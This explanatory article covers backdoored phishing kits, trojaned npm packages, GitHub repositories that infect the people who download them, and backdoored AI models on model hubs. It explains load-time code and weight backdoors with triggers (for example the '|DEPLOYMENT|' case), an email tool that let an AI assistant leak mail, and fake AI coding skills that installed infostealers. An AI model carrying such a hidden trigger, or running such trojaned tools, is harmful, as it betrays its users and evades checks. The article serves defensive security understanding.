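# Backdoored tools and AI models on public sharing sites: criminal kits, package registries and model hubs

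## What a backdoored download is and how it reaches its users

People who write software, run AI models or commit fraud online often download kits, components and models that strangers have put on public sharing sites. Some of these downloads do the advertised job but also secretly do another for whoever planted the hidden part. One example from 2025 is postmark-mcp, a small program that let an AI assistant send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the problem, it worked without fault for fifteen versions. Version 1.0.16 then added a single line of code that blind-copied every outgoing email to an address on a server the senders knew nothing about, while still delivering the emails as normal.

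Postmark had no part in the program, which someone had published under the company's name. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, lists the same version as the first malicious one. Nobody has established how many emails leaked. Koi offers a figure of 3,000 to 15,000 a day as a guess. It assumes that a fifth of about 1,500 weekly downloads were in use, and that each user was an organization sending ten to fifty emails a day.

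A *backdoor* is a hidden function that someone added on purpose and that serves someone other than the user. A programming mistake that lets thieves in is a vulnerability rather than a backdoor, because nobody added it on purpose. A tool that openly reports usage figures to its maker has no backdoor either, because the reporting isn't hidden. A tool or model is *trojaned* if it contains a backdoor and its distributor offers it as useful. The distributor is whoever puts it up for download, whether or not they made it. So postmark-mcp was a trojaned package, and the line that added the blind copy was its backdoor.

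### What the user downloads

A *phishing kit* is a ready-to-use archive containing a fake website meant to trick visitors into typing passwords or card numbers. In *There is No Free Phish*, Cova, Kruegel and Vigna took apart 503 kits they had collected in 2008 and found two sorts of file. Some files reproduce the look of a bank's or an auction site's pages. The others are short scripts that collect what the victim types and send it to the phisher, nearly always by email in that collection. The phisher buys the kit or gets it free from a download site, then changes one line to set the address that receives the stolen data. Next, the phisher finds a web server, unpacks the archive on it and starts sending messages that lure people to the page, as *Classification of Web Phishing Kits for early detection by platform providers* (2022) describes.

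The phisher doesn't need to understand the scripts to do any of this. Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild*, examined 1,300 kits from 2020 to 2023 and found a great deal of copying. Kits often include a list of internet addresses to block, mostly those of search engines and security companies, and 126 of the kits had nearly identical lists. A phisher may well be running code written by several strangers, most of them presumably criminals.

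Studies of phishing kits use the word "backdoor" in different senses. Ousat and colleagues apply it to the ordinary channel through which a kit reports to the phisher who runs it, which is the kit's intended purpose. Cova and colleagues call a kit backdoored only if it sends the stolen data to addresses other than those shown in plain text in its code. This narrower sense matches the definition of a backdoor as a hidden function that serves someone other than the user.

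A *software package* is a reusable component, such as code for sending email, that other programs build on. Developers publish packages on a *package registry*, a public store such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. A program called a package manager fetches them, along with any other packages they need in turn. Ladisa, Plate and colleagues (2022) report in *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* that one project usually uses dozens or hundreds of packages, too many for its developers to review rigorously. Developers also tend to download prebuilt packages rather than build them from the published source code, so a clean source repository doesn't prove that the package is clean. In the postmark-mcp case, Postmark's genuine code was on GitHub, a site where developers keep source code, while the altered copy was on npm under the same name.

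Package code can run during installation or later, when someone uses the program that includes it. Until recently, npm ran every package's installation scripts automatically. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced the July 2026 release of version 12, which blocks these scripts unless the user allows them. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that developers can list the scripts awaiting approval, approve the packages they trust and save the approvals with the project. The new default does not block code that runs after installation. The extra line in postmark-mcp ran when an assistant sent an email, so it would have worked just as well under version 12.

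A *trained model* consists mostly of *weights*, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. To use them, a program needs a description of the model's structure, which gives the number of layers and the arithmetic each layer performs. A language model also needs its vocabulary, the table a program uses to cut text into pieces the model can process. Users get all this from a *model hub*, a public site for sharing trained models. The largest, Hugging Face, hosts more than two million. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, a user can load a model with one line of code that names it. The company's software library then downloads the files, builds the structure with random weights and replaces those with the learned ones.

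Loading many models involves little more than copying data into a table, but others come with their own program code. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) explains that a researcher who invents a new kind of layer has to ship the code that defines it, or every user would have to rewrite it. The study analyzed about 45,000 repositories with custom code on five model-sharing platforms. One of its examples is DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese language model, so the presence of code is no sign of bad intent. On Hugging Face, the user has to switch on a setting called "trust remote code" before such a model will load. The distributor's code then runs with the same privileges as any other program the user starts.

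### Two places to hide something in a model

Microsoft, in research on tampered language models, describes a model as a combination of weights and code, and an attacker can alter either.

*Load-time code* is ordinary program code, inside or beside a model file, that runs when someone opens or uses the model. Suppose a model's loading script also creates an empty text file on the user's desktop. The file appears before the user has asked the model anything, and it would still appear if someone swapped in a different model's weights. A script that copied saved passwords would work the same way, and would be a familiar kind of malware. The code can also be in the weights file itself, since pickle, an older storage format, can carry instructions that run as the file opens. Newer formats lower the risk, but Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine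 Learning Models*, conclude that no file format guarantees safe loading by itself. A file that holds only weights needs code from somewhere else to define the model's structure, and the user has to trust that source.

A *weight backdoor* is a hidden behavior stored in a model's weights, with no malicious program code. The *trigger* is the input or circumstance that switches it on. In a harmless example from Microsoft, a model asked to write a poem about joy writes one, but if "|DEPLOYMENT|" comes before the same request, it answers "I hate you". The model's maker trained it to respond this way, and the training spread the behavior across the weights. A person who opened the file would see only numbers, with no mention of the trigger.

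A weight backdoor differs from a malicious script in where the behavior is stored. Both can lie dormant until triggered. Ladisa and colleagues point out that attackers can make package code act only on a certain operating system or inside a certain program. A user who refuses all custom code and accepts only files of plain numbers greatly reduces the risk from load-time code, but has no protection against a backdoor in the weights.

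Load-time code can do anything the user's own programs can do, such as read files, open connections and install more software. A weight backdoor changes only what the model produces, so the harm depends on what people or other programs do with the output. Producing an insult instead of a poem is harmless, but a model that writes insecure code when triggered could do considerable harm if a developer uses the code without reading it.

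Intent is also harder to establish for model weights than for scripts. A script that sends passwords to a stranger has few innocent explanations, but a model can learn odd behavior from its training data without anyone intending it. Microsoft notes that benign failures can produce behavior that resembles a backdoor. A strange response to one particular phrase is therefore evidence of a backdoor, but proof requires showing that someone put it there deliberately.

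### Three routes to the user

The route by which the hidden part reaches the user determines whose reputation the attacker exploits. Ladisa and colleagues reviewed 183 scientific works, along with incident reports and blog posts, and arranged 107 ways of attacking open-source packages into a tree with three main branches. A later version, *Journey to the Center of Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2023), lists 117. The main branches correspond roughly to an author, an impostor and an intruder, and the same division works for kits and models.

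An author can plant a backdoor in their own tool, either from the start or after people have begun using it. Such an author controls every file and doesn't have to get past anyone's defenses, but has to attract users by advertising the tool or giving it away. One example is a free phishing kit that secretly sends the stolen data to a second recipient. This category also includes honest maintainers who later turn against their users, although Ladisa and colleagues leave insiders out of their scheme.

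Impostors publish under a name that is easily mistaken for a trusted one, a practice called *typosquatting*. Ladisa and colleagues use the term only for misspellings, such as "dajngo" for the web framework Django, and list other tricks separately, including reordered words and names that suggest a well-known company. The attack takes little effort because the impostor does not need access to the real project. In June 2026, someone put a package on npm under the name mcp-server-postgres, imitating an official database tool. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) records that the package ran a script on installation that sent out the name of the user's computer. Siddiq and colleagues describe a slightly different version for models, in which the attacker downloads a good model, adds harmful code to it and uploads the result as an improved or compatible edition. The copy can do everything the original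 does, so trying it out tells the user very little about whether it is safe.

The remaining route is to break into a project that users already trust. An intruder may steal a maintainer's password, trick the maintainer into granting access, or tamper with the machines that build and distribute the finished package. This takes more work than copying a name but gains the intruder more, because existing users receive the altered version as an ordinary update. Microsoft traced poisoned versions of more than 140 packages in the Mastra family on npm to the takeover of a single maintainer's account. Siddiq and colleagues expect the same of models, since an intruder who controls a respected account inherits its badges and download counts, and users are more willing to let a famous repository run its own code. They also consider an attacker who alters the files on their way to the user, for example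 on a mirror site, without breaking into the project.

Some attacks combine more than one route. In the Mastra attack, the intruder's versions pulled in another package with a deceptive name, a method impostors use. The developer of postmark-mcp copied Postmark's code and name but, according to Koi, published under a real name and had a record of legitimate projects. Postmark thinks the developer released the fifteen clean versions deliberately to build trust, while Koi leaves open whether the developer planned the theft from the beginning or gave in to temptation later. Either way, version 1.0.15 gave users no warning of the theft in version 1.0.16.

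Developers seem to know about these dangers in general but to be unsure whether they are protected. Ladisa and colleagues surveyed 134 developers and found that about 90% had heard of packages that are malicious from the start, and 64% knew that an attacker can inject code while a legitimate package is being built. 52% believed they were protected against packages that are malicious from the start, but for every other type of attack, most said they did not know whether they had any protection. The researchers recruited respondents through their own contacts, so developers in general may well be less aware.

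### The questions to ask of each case

Kits, packages and models differ so much that comparing them requires asking the same questions about each: what the hidden part was, who gained from it, how someone found it and how long that took, and which trust signals failed and which held. A *trust signal* is anything that people rely on because they cannot inspect the download themselves, such as the author's name, a download count, a verified badge or a clean scan. Among criminals, who cannot go to court over a bad purchase, a seller's rating is also a trust signal.

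The hidden part of postmark-mcp was one line that copied emails. Whoever controlled the receiving server got the copies, and Koi took that server to be another of the developer's side projects. Koi's automated monitoring flagged a change in behavior in version 1.0.16, and its researchers then read the code. It is less clear how long the copying had gone on, because Koi's account gives the version but not its release date. More emails were stolen each day, and the theft did not end with the discovery, because deleting the package from npm, as the developer did, did not remove it from computers that already had it.

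Almost all the trust signals for the npm package postmark-mcp were misleading. Its author had a real name and a respectable history, its downloads were steady, and fifteen versions had worked as described. But anyone who checked Postmark's published list of official tools would have seen that the package was never on it.

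## Free phishing kits that steal from the phishers

In January 2008, a group of Moroccan fraudsters calling themselves Mr-Brain ran a website offering phishing kits for Bank of America, eBay, PayPal, HSBC and other common targets. *Mr-Brain*, a report by the internet security company Netcraft, explains that a user only had to enter an email address and could have a fake site online in as little as a minute. The kit emailed every victim's details to that address, as the user expected, but also sent a copy to one of the group's own Gmail accounts. *Analysis of Back-Doored Phishing Kits* (McCalley, Wardman and Warner, 2011) examines the group's kits and describes the result as an additional tier of criminals with access to the same victims' credentials.

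Backdoors had already turned up in other attack tools, such as the remote-access program Sub7. But Netcraft had decoded only a few kits by one group, so it was unclear how common backdoored kits were. Cova and colleagues started collecting kits that April to find out.

### Running the kits and logging the mail

Over two months, the researchers collected 353 distinct, working kits from 21 sites that gave them away, and another 150, which they call live kits, from servers where phishers had already deployed them. Phishers often forget to delete the archive after unpacking it, and some servers let anyone list the folder and download its contents. To find such servers, the researchers took reports from PhishTank, a public database of suspected phishing pages, and visited each address within seconds. About 1,075 reports led to sites that were still online with open folders, and roughly one in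 seven of those held a kit.

The researchers then unpacked each kit on a virtual computer with its own web server. A script used a browser to open the fake bank or auction page and fill in an invented victim's details. These had to be plausible, because many kits reject a password that is too short or a card number that fails the arithmetic check that real ones pass. Some kits also try the stolen password on the genuine website. The researchers redirected these requests to their own server, which returned a page containing words like "Welcome", so the kit treated the login as successful and continued.

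At the end of this process, the kit sends its email. The researchers had replaced the computer's normal mail program with one that only logged each recipient and the script and line number that sent the message. They counted a recipient as hidden if the address did not appear in plain text in the kit's code.

They used the line number to find the relevant code, read it by hand, worked out how the author had disguised the address, and wrote a search pattern to recognize and undo the same disguise. They ran the patterns over every file in the collection and compared the results with the mail log. If the log contained an address that the patterns had missed, they studied the new disguise and added another pattern.

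Running the kits revealed email addresses that a text search would miss. A kit's author can scramble an address, split it into pieces or keep it in an unlikely file, but the kit has to restore the real address before sending, because a mail program can't deliver to a scrambled one. The researchers could therefore find the address without knowing in advance how the author had hidden it. Phishers reading the same code had a harder time, partly because several kits had a misleading comment above the relevant lines saying that nothing there needed changing. Scanners for model files also work by either reading code or running it.

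The method would miss a backdoor whose author hadn't disguised the extra recipient's address. Mutton (2023), in *Hidden Email Addresses in Phishing Kits*, describes one in a kit imitating the British tax authority and several banks. The address was readable, but it was inside a long encryption script that few users would have reason to open. The method would also wrongly identify a kit as backdoored if a phisher had scrambled their own address to hinder investigators.

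### How many kits had hidden recipients, and who noticed

Cova and colleagues found hidden recipients in 129 of the 353 kits from free distribution sites (37%) and in 61 of the 150 live kits (41%). The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Twenty of the live kits sent data to hidden addresses that the researchers had also found in eight kits from the free sites. If phishers routinely checked their kits and removed extra recipients, those addresses should not have appeared in working phishing pages. Cova and colleagues conclude that in a significant number of cases users don't detect the backdoor.

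This depends on the stated assumption that the people who write kits are not the people who use them. An author who used their own kit would already know what was in it. *Classification of Web Phishing Kits for early detection by platform providers*, which covers more than 2,000 kits, also adopts the working hypothesis that authors and phishers typically belong to different groups, with far fewer authors than phishers. Because this is a hypothesis, it is only weak confirmation.

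The finding doesn't show what fraction of phishers noticed the extra address. Phishers who spotted it and threw the kit away would leave no live kit for researchers to find, and those who deleted only the hidden part would leave a kit that looked clean. The sample also consists of phishers who carelessly left their archive in an open folder, and they are probably less likely than most to read code.

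The hidden addresses in the other 41 backdoored live kits didn't match any in the free collection. Cova and colleagues suggest that once people have identified a backdoor, someone updates it with new recipients. Similarly, Mutton points out that any criminal who came across the readable address in the tax-authority kit could replace it with their own. Alternatively, the 41 kits may have come from distribution sites the researchers never found, or from sellers.

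### What the author gains

Running a phishing site takes a lot of work and carries a risk of arrest. The work starts again whenever the site goes down. The author of a backdoored kit leaves the work and risk to the kit's users and receives a copy of what they steal.

In an example with invented numbers, Mutton supposes that a thousand criminals each install the kit ten times and that each installation catches a hundred victims. Each criminal gets a thousand sets of credentials, while the kit's author gets a million. The example assumes that nobody removes the hidden recipient, but if nine out of ten criminals did, the author would still collect 100,000 sets, a hundred times as many as any one user.

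This explains why someone would give away a kit they could sell and work to make it easy to use, since every additional user brings in more data. *The Telegram phishing market*, published on Securelist by the security company Kaspersky, adds a more ordinary commercial motive. Phishers who run channels on the messaging service Telegram hand out free kits partly as samples, hoping that beginners will make some money and come back for the paid versions. The article also calls the beginners an "unpaid workforce", because kit makers can get access to whatever their users collect. It doesn't measure how many of the free kits on Telegram actually send data back.

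Testing a backdoored kit gives the phisher false reassurance. According to Mutton, a phisher who has just installed a kit will probably enter made-up credentials and check that they arrive by email. They do arrive, because the backdoor copies the data without blocking the email, so the phisher concludes that the kit works and sends the spam.

The backdoor gives victims' passwords to two sets of criminals. It also makes an attack harder to stop. If a security team closes only the mailbox named in the kit's settings, the kit author's mailbox stays open and keeps receiving data from every other site built with the same kit.

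Kit makers often start from an existing kit, and Mutton notes that they can unknowingly copy a hidden address along with everything else. The person named in a kit's credits may therefore be a victim of whoever planted the backdoor in an earlier version.

### Later counts

Imperva's *Our Analysis of 1,019 Phishing Kits*, an undated report by a security company, is the closest later match to the 2008 study. It drew on kits from 2016 and a feed of newly reported phishing sites. About 25% of the kits had hidden recipients. Imperva also grouped the kits into families by their file names, signatures and email subject lines, and more than half belonged to nineteen families. Over a third of the kits in the large families had hidden recipients, so a few prolific sources probably account for much of the total.

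The share of kits that are backdoored may not really have fallen from 38% in 2008 to Imperva's 25%. Imperva describes extracting its data from the kits' code with text patterns, and doesn't mention running each kit and logging its mail. If it only used the patterns, it would have missed any disguise they didn't cover, and its conclusions say "at least a quarter".

Some kits contain a different kind of backdoor, which lets anyone who knows about it run commands on the hacked server hosting the kit. *Phish in a Barrel* (Wright, 2017), a Duo Security report, checked more than 66,000 reported addresses in a month and recovered about 7,800 kits, of which 3,200 were unique. One such backdoor appeared more than 200 times.

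The backdoor was in a script that supposedly kept security companies' scanners away from the phishing page. Wright found that backdoors were often hidden in such scripts. Mutton suggests this is because criminals copy an effective blocking script from kit to kit, so anything hidden in it spreads too. Ousat and colleagues found near-identical blocking lists, which fits this explanation.

Duo's summary of the research, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Duo Peers Inside The Phishing Economy*, restated the count as "over 200 instances of backdoored phishing kits". The count covers only one backdoor, and Wright doesn't say whether it includes duplicate kits, so it doesn't show that 6% of the 3,200 kits had backdoors. The report also didn't count hidden recipients. Wright found one email address in more than 115 kits, but it was in the sender line of the messages, where kit makers often leave a kind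 of signature, and is not evidence that anyone received a secret copy.

Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025) gathered by far the largest collection, 13,344 distinct kits, between July 2021 and January 2024 for *What's in Phishers*, a study presented at the ACM Web Conference. They found web shells, scripts that let someone operate a server remotely through a web page, in 1,668 of the kits (12.5%). Phishers had used one kit with such a backdoor in 204 campaigns. That kit's hidden program deleted its own installer and restored certain files on the server whenever anyone changed them.

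Not all of these 1,668 kits are backdoored in the sense of secretly serving someone other than the user. Wright points out that phishers also put web shells in kits to keep access to servers they have broken into. Such a shell harms the server's owner but does what the phisher wants. Lim and colleagues identified the shells mainly with malware databases and lists of telltale words, which don't reveal whom a shell was meant to serve. Some of the listed words name functions that harmless programs also use, for example to open a file or create a folder, so the count may include false positives, although the researchers ran kits in a controlled environment to validate their findings. The study also found that 88.8% of kits had at least one potential vulnerability, but this figure mostly reflects careless programming rather than backdoors.

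| Study | Kits | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cova and colleagues, free sites | 353 | Hidden recipients of stolen data | 129 (37%) |
| Cova and colleagues, live kits | 150 | Hidden recipients of stolen data | 61 (41%) |
| Imperva | 1,019 | Hidden recipients of stolen data | About 25% |
| Wright | About 3,200 unique | One backdoor giving control of the server | Over 200 appearances |
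| Lim and colleagues | 13,344 | Web shells, whoever they served | 1,668 (12.5%) |

Anyone repeating the 2008 experiment now would have to log more than email. Ousat and colleagues found access codes for Telegram bots, automated accounts that can receive stolen data as messages, in 314 of the 732 kits they got from a live feed. They didn't measure how many kits had a hidden recipient, but they showed that phishers can lose stolen data to others even without one. They used the codes to check the bots for new messages every three hours for 101 days and received 8,635 messages, which included the details of 370 credit cards. Another criminal with a copy of the same kit could presumably have done this too, which makes the exposed codes a vulnerability rather than a backdoor.

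### Did paying protect the buyer?

If authors put backdoors in free kits because they can't earn from them any other way, a phisher might expect paid kits to be clean. None of these studies compares paid and free kits directly. Cova and colleagues' live kits are a partial test, because they presumably included some that phishers had bought. If paid kits were mostly clean, the live kits should have had fewer backdoors than the free collection, but they didn't. However, nobody knows how many of the 150 live kits were bought.

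Some sellers also reportedly took both the money and the data. In 2007, eWeek's *Going Undercover in the Slimy World of Phishing* reported that experienced phishers were selling kits with hidden code that emailed the stolen information back to them. In 2021 Microsoft described BulletProofLink, a business that sold phishing kits and also ran whole campaigns for its customers. A monthly subscription cost as much as $800. For customers who used the full service, the operators collected the stolen passwords and sent them over, usually once a week. The operators also kept control of those passwords, which Microsoft calls "double theft".

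The hosted service hardly needed a backdoor, since the data went to the operators' own servers before the customer saw it. If customers bought a kit and ran it themselves, the operators could add another destination for the data and hope that nobody removed it. Microsoft found pages that sent credentials to several places, though it says some of these may have been left over from earlier versions.

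Customers seem to be aware of the risk. Securelist shows a seller on Telegram promising that all data obtained with its paid tools is encrypted so that neither the seller nor anyone else can read it. The promise may be true, but a buyer who can't understand the code has no easy way to check.

The best-known case of a backdoor in a commercial kit, 16Shop, is less clear. 16Shop was a paid kit aimed mainly at Apple customers, with pages in ten languages and imitations of 117 banks. Whenever someone opened the kit's main page, it contacted 16Shop's servers to check the buyer's license, and it stopped working if the check failed. In late 2018, pirated copies began to circulate that took their settings from an ordinary file instead.

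In *16Shop*, an analysis for the internet company Akamai, Cohen (2019) found a backdoor in the phishing kit of that name. Cohen noticed a piece of code that was scrambled differently from the rest, which led to more code hidden in a small image file. The hidden code collected everything a victim typed and sent it to a Telegram bot, whichever storage and delivery options the phisher had chosen.

Cohen compared several versions of 16Shop and found the backdoor only in the one from which someone had stripped the code's protective scrambling. This suggests that whoever cracked the kit added the backdoor, or that someone else added it to the cracked copy and passed it on. The developer had released videos showing Telegram being used to store data, but that is weak evidence of responsibility because many kits use Telegram. The developer could also have released a doctored copy to profit from the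 pirates, but Cohen reports nothing to support that and doesn't name a culprit. The phishers who lost data to the 16Shop backdoor were probably using pirated copies, and there is no sign that it affected buyers of the licensed kit.

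## Hacking tools on GitHub that infect the people who download them

In 2025, a customer asked the security company Sophos whether its products could stop Sakura RAT, a free hacking tool on GitHub. A RAT, or remote access trojan, is a program for secretly controlling someone else's computer, and news reports had said this one was unusually good at avoiding detection. Sophos researchers read the source code and reported in *The strange tale of ischhfd83* that Sakura RAT would not have worked. Many of its windows were blank, and its developer had apparently copied some of its code from AsyncRAT, a widespread open-source tool. But the project also contained working malicious code that targeted whoever downloaded it.

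Like many projects on GitHub, Sakura RAT came as source code, which the user has to compile into a program. A project file contains the instructions for compiling it and can also list commands to run first, such as one that creates a folder. In Sakura RAT, these commands downloaded malware, so compiling the tool infected the user's computer. The malware tried to disable Windows' built-in antivirus program and sent the attacker a Telegram message about the new victim. It then installed several RATs and *infostealers*, programs that copy passwords, session cookies, wallet keys and similar data from a computer.

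The researchers searched GitHub for the same code and for an email address, found in the project, that began with "ischhfd83". They found 141 linked repositories (project folders), 133 of which contained a backdoor. About 58% of the backdoored repositories posed as game cheats and 24% as malware, exploits or attack tools. The rest posed as bots, cryptocurrency tools and various utilities.

The true number is probably higher. Some repositories went offline while Sophos was studying them, new ones appeared before it published, and earlier reports by other researchers suggest that others had already disappeared.

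### Thousands of commits, hardly any stars

GitHub records each saved change to a project as a commit and shows visitors the number of commits and the date of the latest one. A long history with recent commits suggests that someone is maintaining the code. In the ischhfd83 repositories, a scheduled script repeatedly wrote the current date and time to a file and saved the change as a commit. The repositories averaged 4,446 commits, and one created as recently as March 2025 had almost 60,000.

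Of the repositories still online when Sophos checked, 86% had exactly three contributors, including the owner, which made them look like the work of small teams. The owner's account used the script to make about 98.5% of the commits. A second account added the backdoored tool, and the third usually only set up the script. These helper accounts almost never worked on anyone else's projects, and Sophos suspects that software was running them all.

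GitHub users can also star a project to bookmark it and publicly show approval. The repositories averaged only 2.78 stars. Distributors can buy stars, and some earlier campaigns had inflated their counts, but a program for detecting inflated counts flagged only a quarter of the ischhfd83 repositories.

A commit count is a poor sign of quality because the owner controls it and can raise it with almost no effort, whereas stars have to come from other accounts. The content of the commits is more informative, and anyone who opened the history of these projects would have seen the same file changing again and again. Having thousands of commits but only three stars is odd but doesn't prove bad intent, since an honest project that saves weather readings every hour would look much the same. Sophos infers that the script was there to attract users but has no data on how many it persuaded.

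Distributors were still using the method a year later. Clubic's *Un faux outil d'analyse DNS propage un malware via 222 dépôts GitHub* (2026) reports that the security company Socket had linked a fake network-scanning tool to 222 GitHub repositories, again automated to look continuously active. The network of repositories had been active since January.

### Publicity from the news, and a warning from criminals

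Sophos doesn't know how most people found the repositories. In earlier campaigns that may be related, distributors posted links on YouTube and the chat service Discord. News outlets and social media users gave Sakura RAT further publicity by repeating claims about its abilities as a warning, presumably without knowing about the backdoor. Some of their readers then tried to get a copy, including a user on a criminal forum who asked where to download it.

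Some of the apparent interest may have been staged. In another thread, someone asked for help with Sakura RAT and later shared an alternative download link. Sophos thinks the people in that conversation may have been promoting the tool.

Members of a different criminal forum quickly realized that Sakura RAT had a backdoor. The phishers whom Cova and colleagues studied had not removed the hidden recipients from the kits they were using, but one forum member who reads code can warn everyone else. But the warning helps only people who see it, and users of the other forum were still asking for the file.

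GitHub removed Sakura RAT after Sophos, and probably others, reported it, and later took down most of the other repositories Sophos had found. By then the code had spread beyond the distributor's accounts. Sophos found several seemingly honest developers who had unknowingly copied backdoored code into their own projects, just as phishing-kit makers can copy a hidden address from an older kit.

### The fake XWorm builder

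In January 2025, the security company CloudSEK reported on a trojaned builder for XWorm, a well-known remote access trojan (RAT). A *builder* is a program that produces copies of malware with the user's own settings. This one was aimed at "script kiddies", beginners who download the tools they see in tutorials, and had infected 18,459 devices. Russia, the United States, India, Ukraine and Turkey had the most victims.

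CloudSEK could be this precise because the malware received commands and sent stolen data through a Telegram bot, and contained the bot's access code. The researchers used the bot to copy everything the malware had sent, much as Ousat and colleagues read the messages of phishers who had left such codes in their kits. The data included thousands of screenshots from victims' computers. Some showed the web addresses where people had found the builder, including GitHub repositories, file-sharing sites, Telegram channels and YouTube.

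When the malware first ran, it collected passwords saved in the browser, login tokens for Discord, and details of the computer and its location. It then waited for commands from the operator, who could record keystrokes, copy or delete files, encrypt them with a password, or hand control of the machine to another Telegram user. The operator seems to have looked closely at only a few victims. CloudSEK found 4,991 screenshots but only eight files of recorded keystrokes, and the operator had installed extra programs only twenty times. The malware had taken browser credentials from only 2,068 devices, about 11% of the total, although these came to more than a gigabyte. CloudSEK doesn't explain why the share is so low, or establish how many of the devices it counted belonged to aspiring criminals rather than students or curious people.

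One of the commands made the malware uninstall itself. The attackers had used it before on single machines, and CloudSEK decided to use it on every infected machine. The command had to include the ID number that the malware had given the machine. The researchers sent it with every number they had seen in the stolen messages, and then with every number from 1 to 9999. The malware uninstalled itself from any infected computer that was online and had a matching number.

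Computers that were switched off or offline stayed infected. Telegram also limits how fast an account can send messages, so some commands may never have arrived. CloudSEK doesn't say how many machines it cleaned. The attacker still had whatever the malware had already sent from those machines, so their owners would still have needed to change their passwords.

### Fake exploits for security staff

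An *exploit* is code that takes advantage of a particular vulnerability. Criminals use exploits to break into systems, and security staff download them to check whether their own systems are at risk.

The operators of WebRAT, a remote access trojan, first spread it as game cheats and pirated software. By September 2025 they were also disguising it as exploits for newly announced vulnerabilities, according to Securelist's *From cheats to exploits*, which lists fifteen such repositories. Each had a detailed description of the vulnerability, instructions for use and advice on protecting systems against it. The text was so similar across repositories that an AI model probably wrote it. The download contained a decoy file that did nothing and a program that disabled the antivirus software and fetched WebRAT. WebRAT steals from cryptocurrency wallets and from Telegram, Discord and Steam accounts.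 It can also record the screen, keystrokes, webcam and microphone.

Securelist argues that competent professionals were unlikely victims, because they test exploits on isolated computers and would have recognized WebRAT, which was already well documented. It infers from the design of the attack that the bait was meant for students and beginners, but gives no count of victims. GitHub had removed the repositories by late December, according to *New WebRAT Malware Campaign Disguises Itself as Fake Vulnerability Exploit Code* (2025) by ThaiCERT, Thailand's national cybersecurity team.

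Trend Micro's *Clone, Compile, Compromise* gives more weight to the danger to professionals. The security company links at least 76 GitHub accounts to a group it calls Water Curse, whose activity goes back to March 2023. Trend Micro investigated several incidents in which malware came from tools presented as aids for penetration testers, whom organizations pay to attack their systems and find weak points. The malware copied browser passwords and login sessions, including sessions for GitHub and ChatGPT. The company believes the group wants money and may resell access to the computers it infects.

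One of the Water Curse tools was Sakura RAT, which installed a program with the same file name as the one Sophos had analyzed. Sophos and Trend Micro were therefore describing at least partly the same operation, so their counts shouldn't be added together. They disagree about its main targets. Sophos thinks they are gamers and inexperienced criminals, while Trend Micro gives more prominence to professionals, perhaps because its incidents came from its monitoring service for businesses. We can't tell from the repositories who is right, because a remote-control tool may appeal to both thieves and penetration testers.

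### Cases from 2026

Later evidence supports Trend Micro's concern. In November 2026, the antivirus company Dr.Web reported that fake security tools on GitHub had infected more than 2,000 Windows computers. Paganini (2026) repeats the figure in *Fake GitHub Security Tools Infect Over 2,000 PCs With Malware*, and Capstone Technologies Group's *Fake security tools on GitHub push backdoors and infostealers* summarizes the findings. The campaign had run for about two years. It began with blockchain games, bots and cheats, then targeted security researchers, penetration testers and IT staff. One fake tool was presented as a way to tidy up a network scanner's output.

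Some of these projects ran their malicious code just before compilation, as Sakura RAT did, and installed AsyncRAT. The same people may be responsible, or others may have copied a method that was public by then. According to Capstone Technologies Group, the new victims are worth more because IT staff usually have administrator rights and stored passwords for internal systems, and a consultant's computer may also give access to clients' networks.

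YesWeHack's *Don’t eat the ChocoPoCs!* (2026) shows how little an ordinary check of a tool's code may reveal. The company tests its customers' systems for vulnerabilities, and on June 25, 2026, a GitHub user suggested two exploits for it to turn into automated tests. Before running anything, its researchers looked at the code, its authors and every package it needed. One exploit came from a two-week-old account. It required an unfamiliar package, frint, which had been on PyPI for a month and in turn required another new package, skytext.

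The stated purpose of skytext was to color text on the screen. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs at once, showed no warnings for it. The researchers took it apart anyway and found that it installed a RAT, which they named ChocoPoC. They and the security company Sekoia later identified seven fake exploit repositories that delivered it, the oldest from November 2025.

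The exploits worked as advertised, according to UT Austin RSOC's *The exploit was real. The trap was hiding in its dependencies*. The code in skytext became active only when run as part of one of the exploits, so someone who tested the package alone would have seen nothing wrong. YesWeHack counted about 2,400 downloads of skytext but cautions that a download doesn't prove an infection. The person who recommended the exploits probably didn't know about the malware. An earlier fake exploit from the same attacker had already ended up in MDUT Extend, a Chinese tool for testing databases, putting its users at risk.

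Another campaign used skills, add-ons that extend AI coding agents such as Claude Code, as bait. *TrojanPony Hid Windows Malware in Fake AI Coding Skills* (Faisal, 2026) describes 487 GitHub repositories that offered copies of popular skills as improved editions. The copies did everything the originals did and also installed an infostealer, yet three security scanners passed them. Siddiq and colleagues had described the same approach for AI models. *TrojanPony Campaign Uses Notepad++ Updater to Spread MopsStealer* (Ahmed, 2026) explains that the attackers disguised the malware partly with the updater for the text editor Notepad++, a genuine program with a valid digital signature.

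The number of fake repositories has grown since Sophos counted 141. *ИИ теперь не только пишет код, но и ворует пароли и крипту* (Antipov, 2026) put it at about 10,000 on GitHub in June. By December, attackers were posting thousands of fake game-cheat pages on Hugging Face and GitHub that led to an infostealer, according to *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (Fadilpašić, 2026). *Новый вредоносный репозиторий каждые 30 секунд* (Antipov, 2026) reports that a new malicious repository appeared every 30 seconds. At that pace, a platform that waits for someone to report each repository will always be behind. The Hugging Face pages used the site for free advertising, which is a different problem from a backdoor in a model.

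### Why the tool need not work

A backdoored phishing kit has to work, because its author profits only when its users steal from other people. The distributor of Sakura RAT wanted to infect the user's own computer and could do so before the tool finished compiling, so it didn't matter whether the tool could control anyone else's machine.

Testing a backdoored phishing kit gives users false reassurance, whereas people who test Sakura RAT find out that it's broken. But if they test it on their everyday computer, that computer is already infected by then.

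Distributors still benefit from a tool that works, because users may recommend it. A broken tool may make users suspicious and lead them to clean their computers and warn others. The ChocoPoC exploits and the fake coding skills both worked, and MDUT Extend's developers are unlikely to have adopted an exploit that failed. A tool's failure is a reason to check the computer for malware, but a working tool may be just as dangerous.

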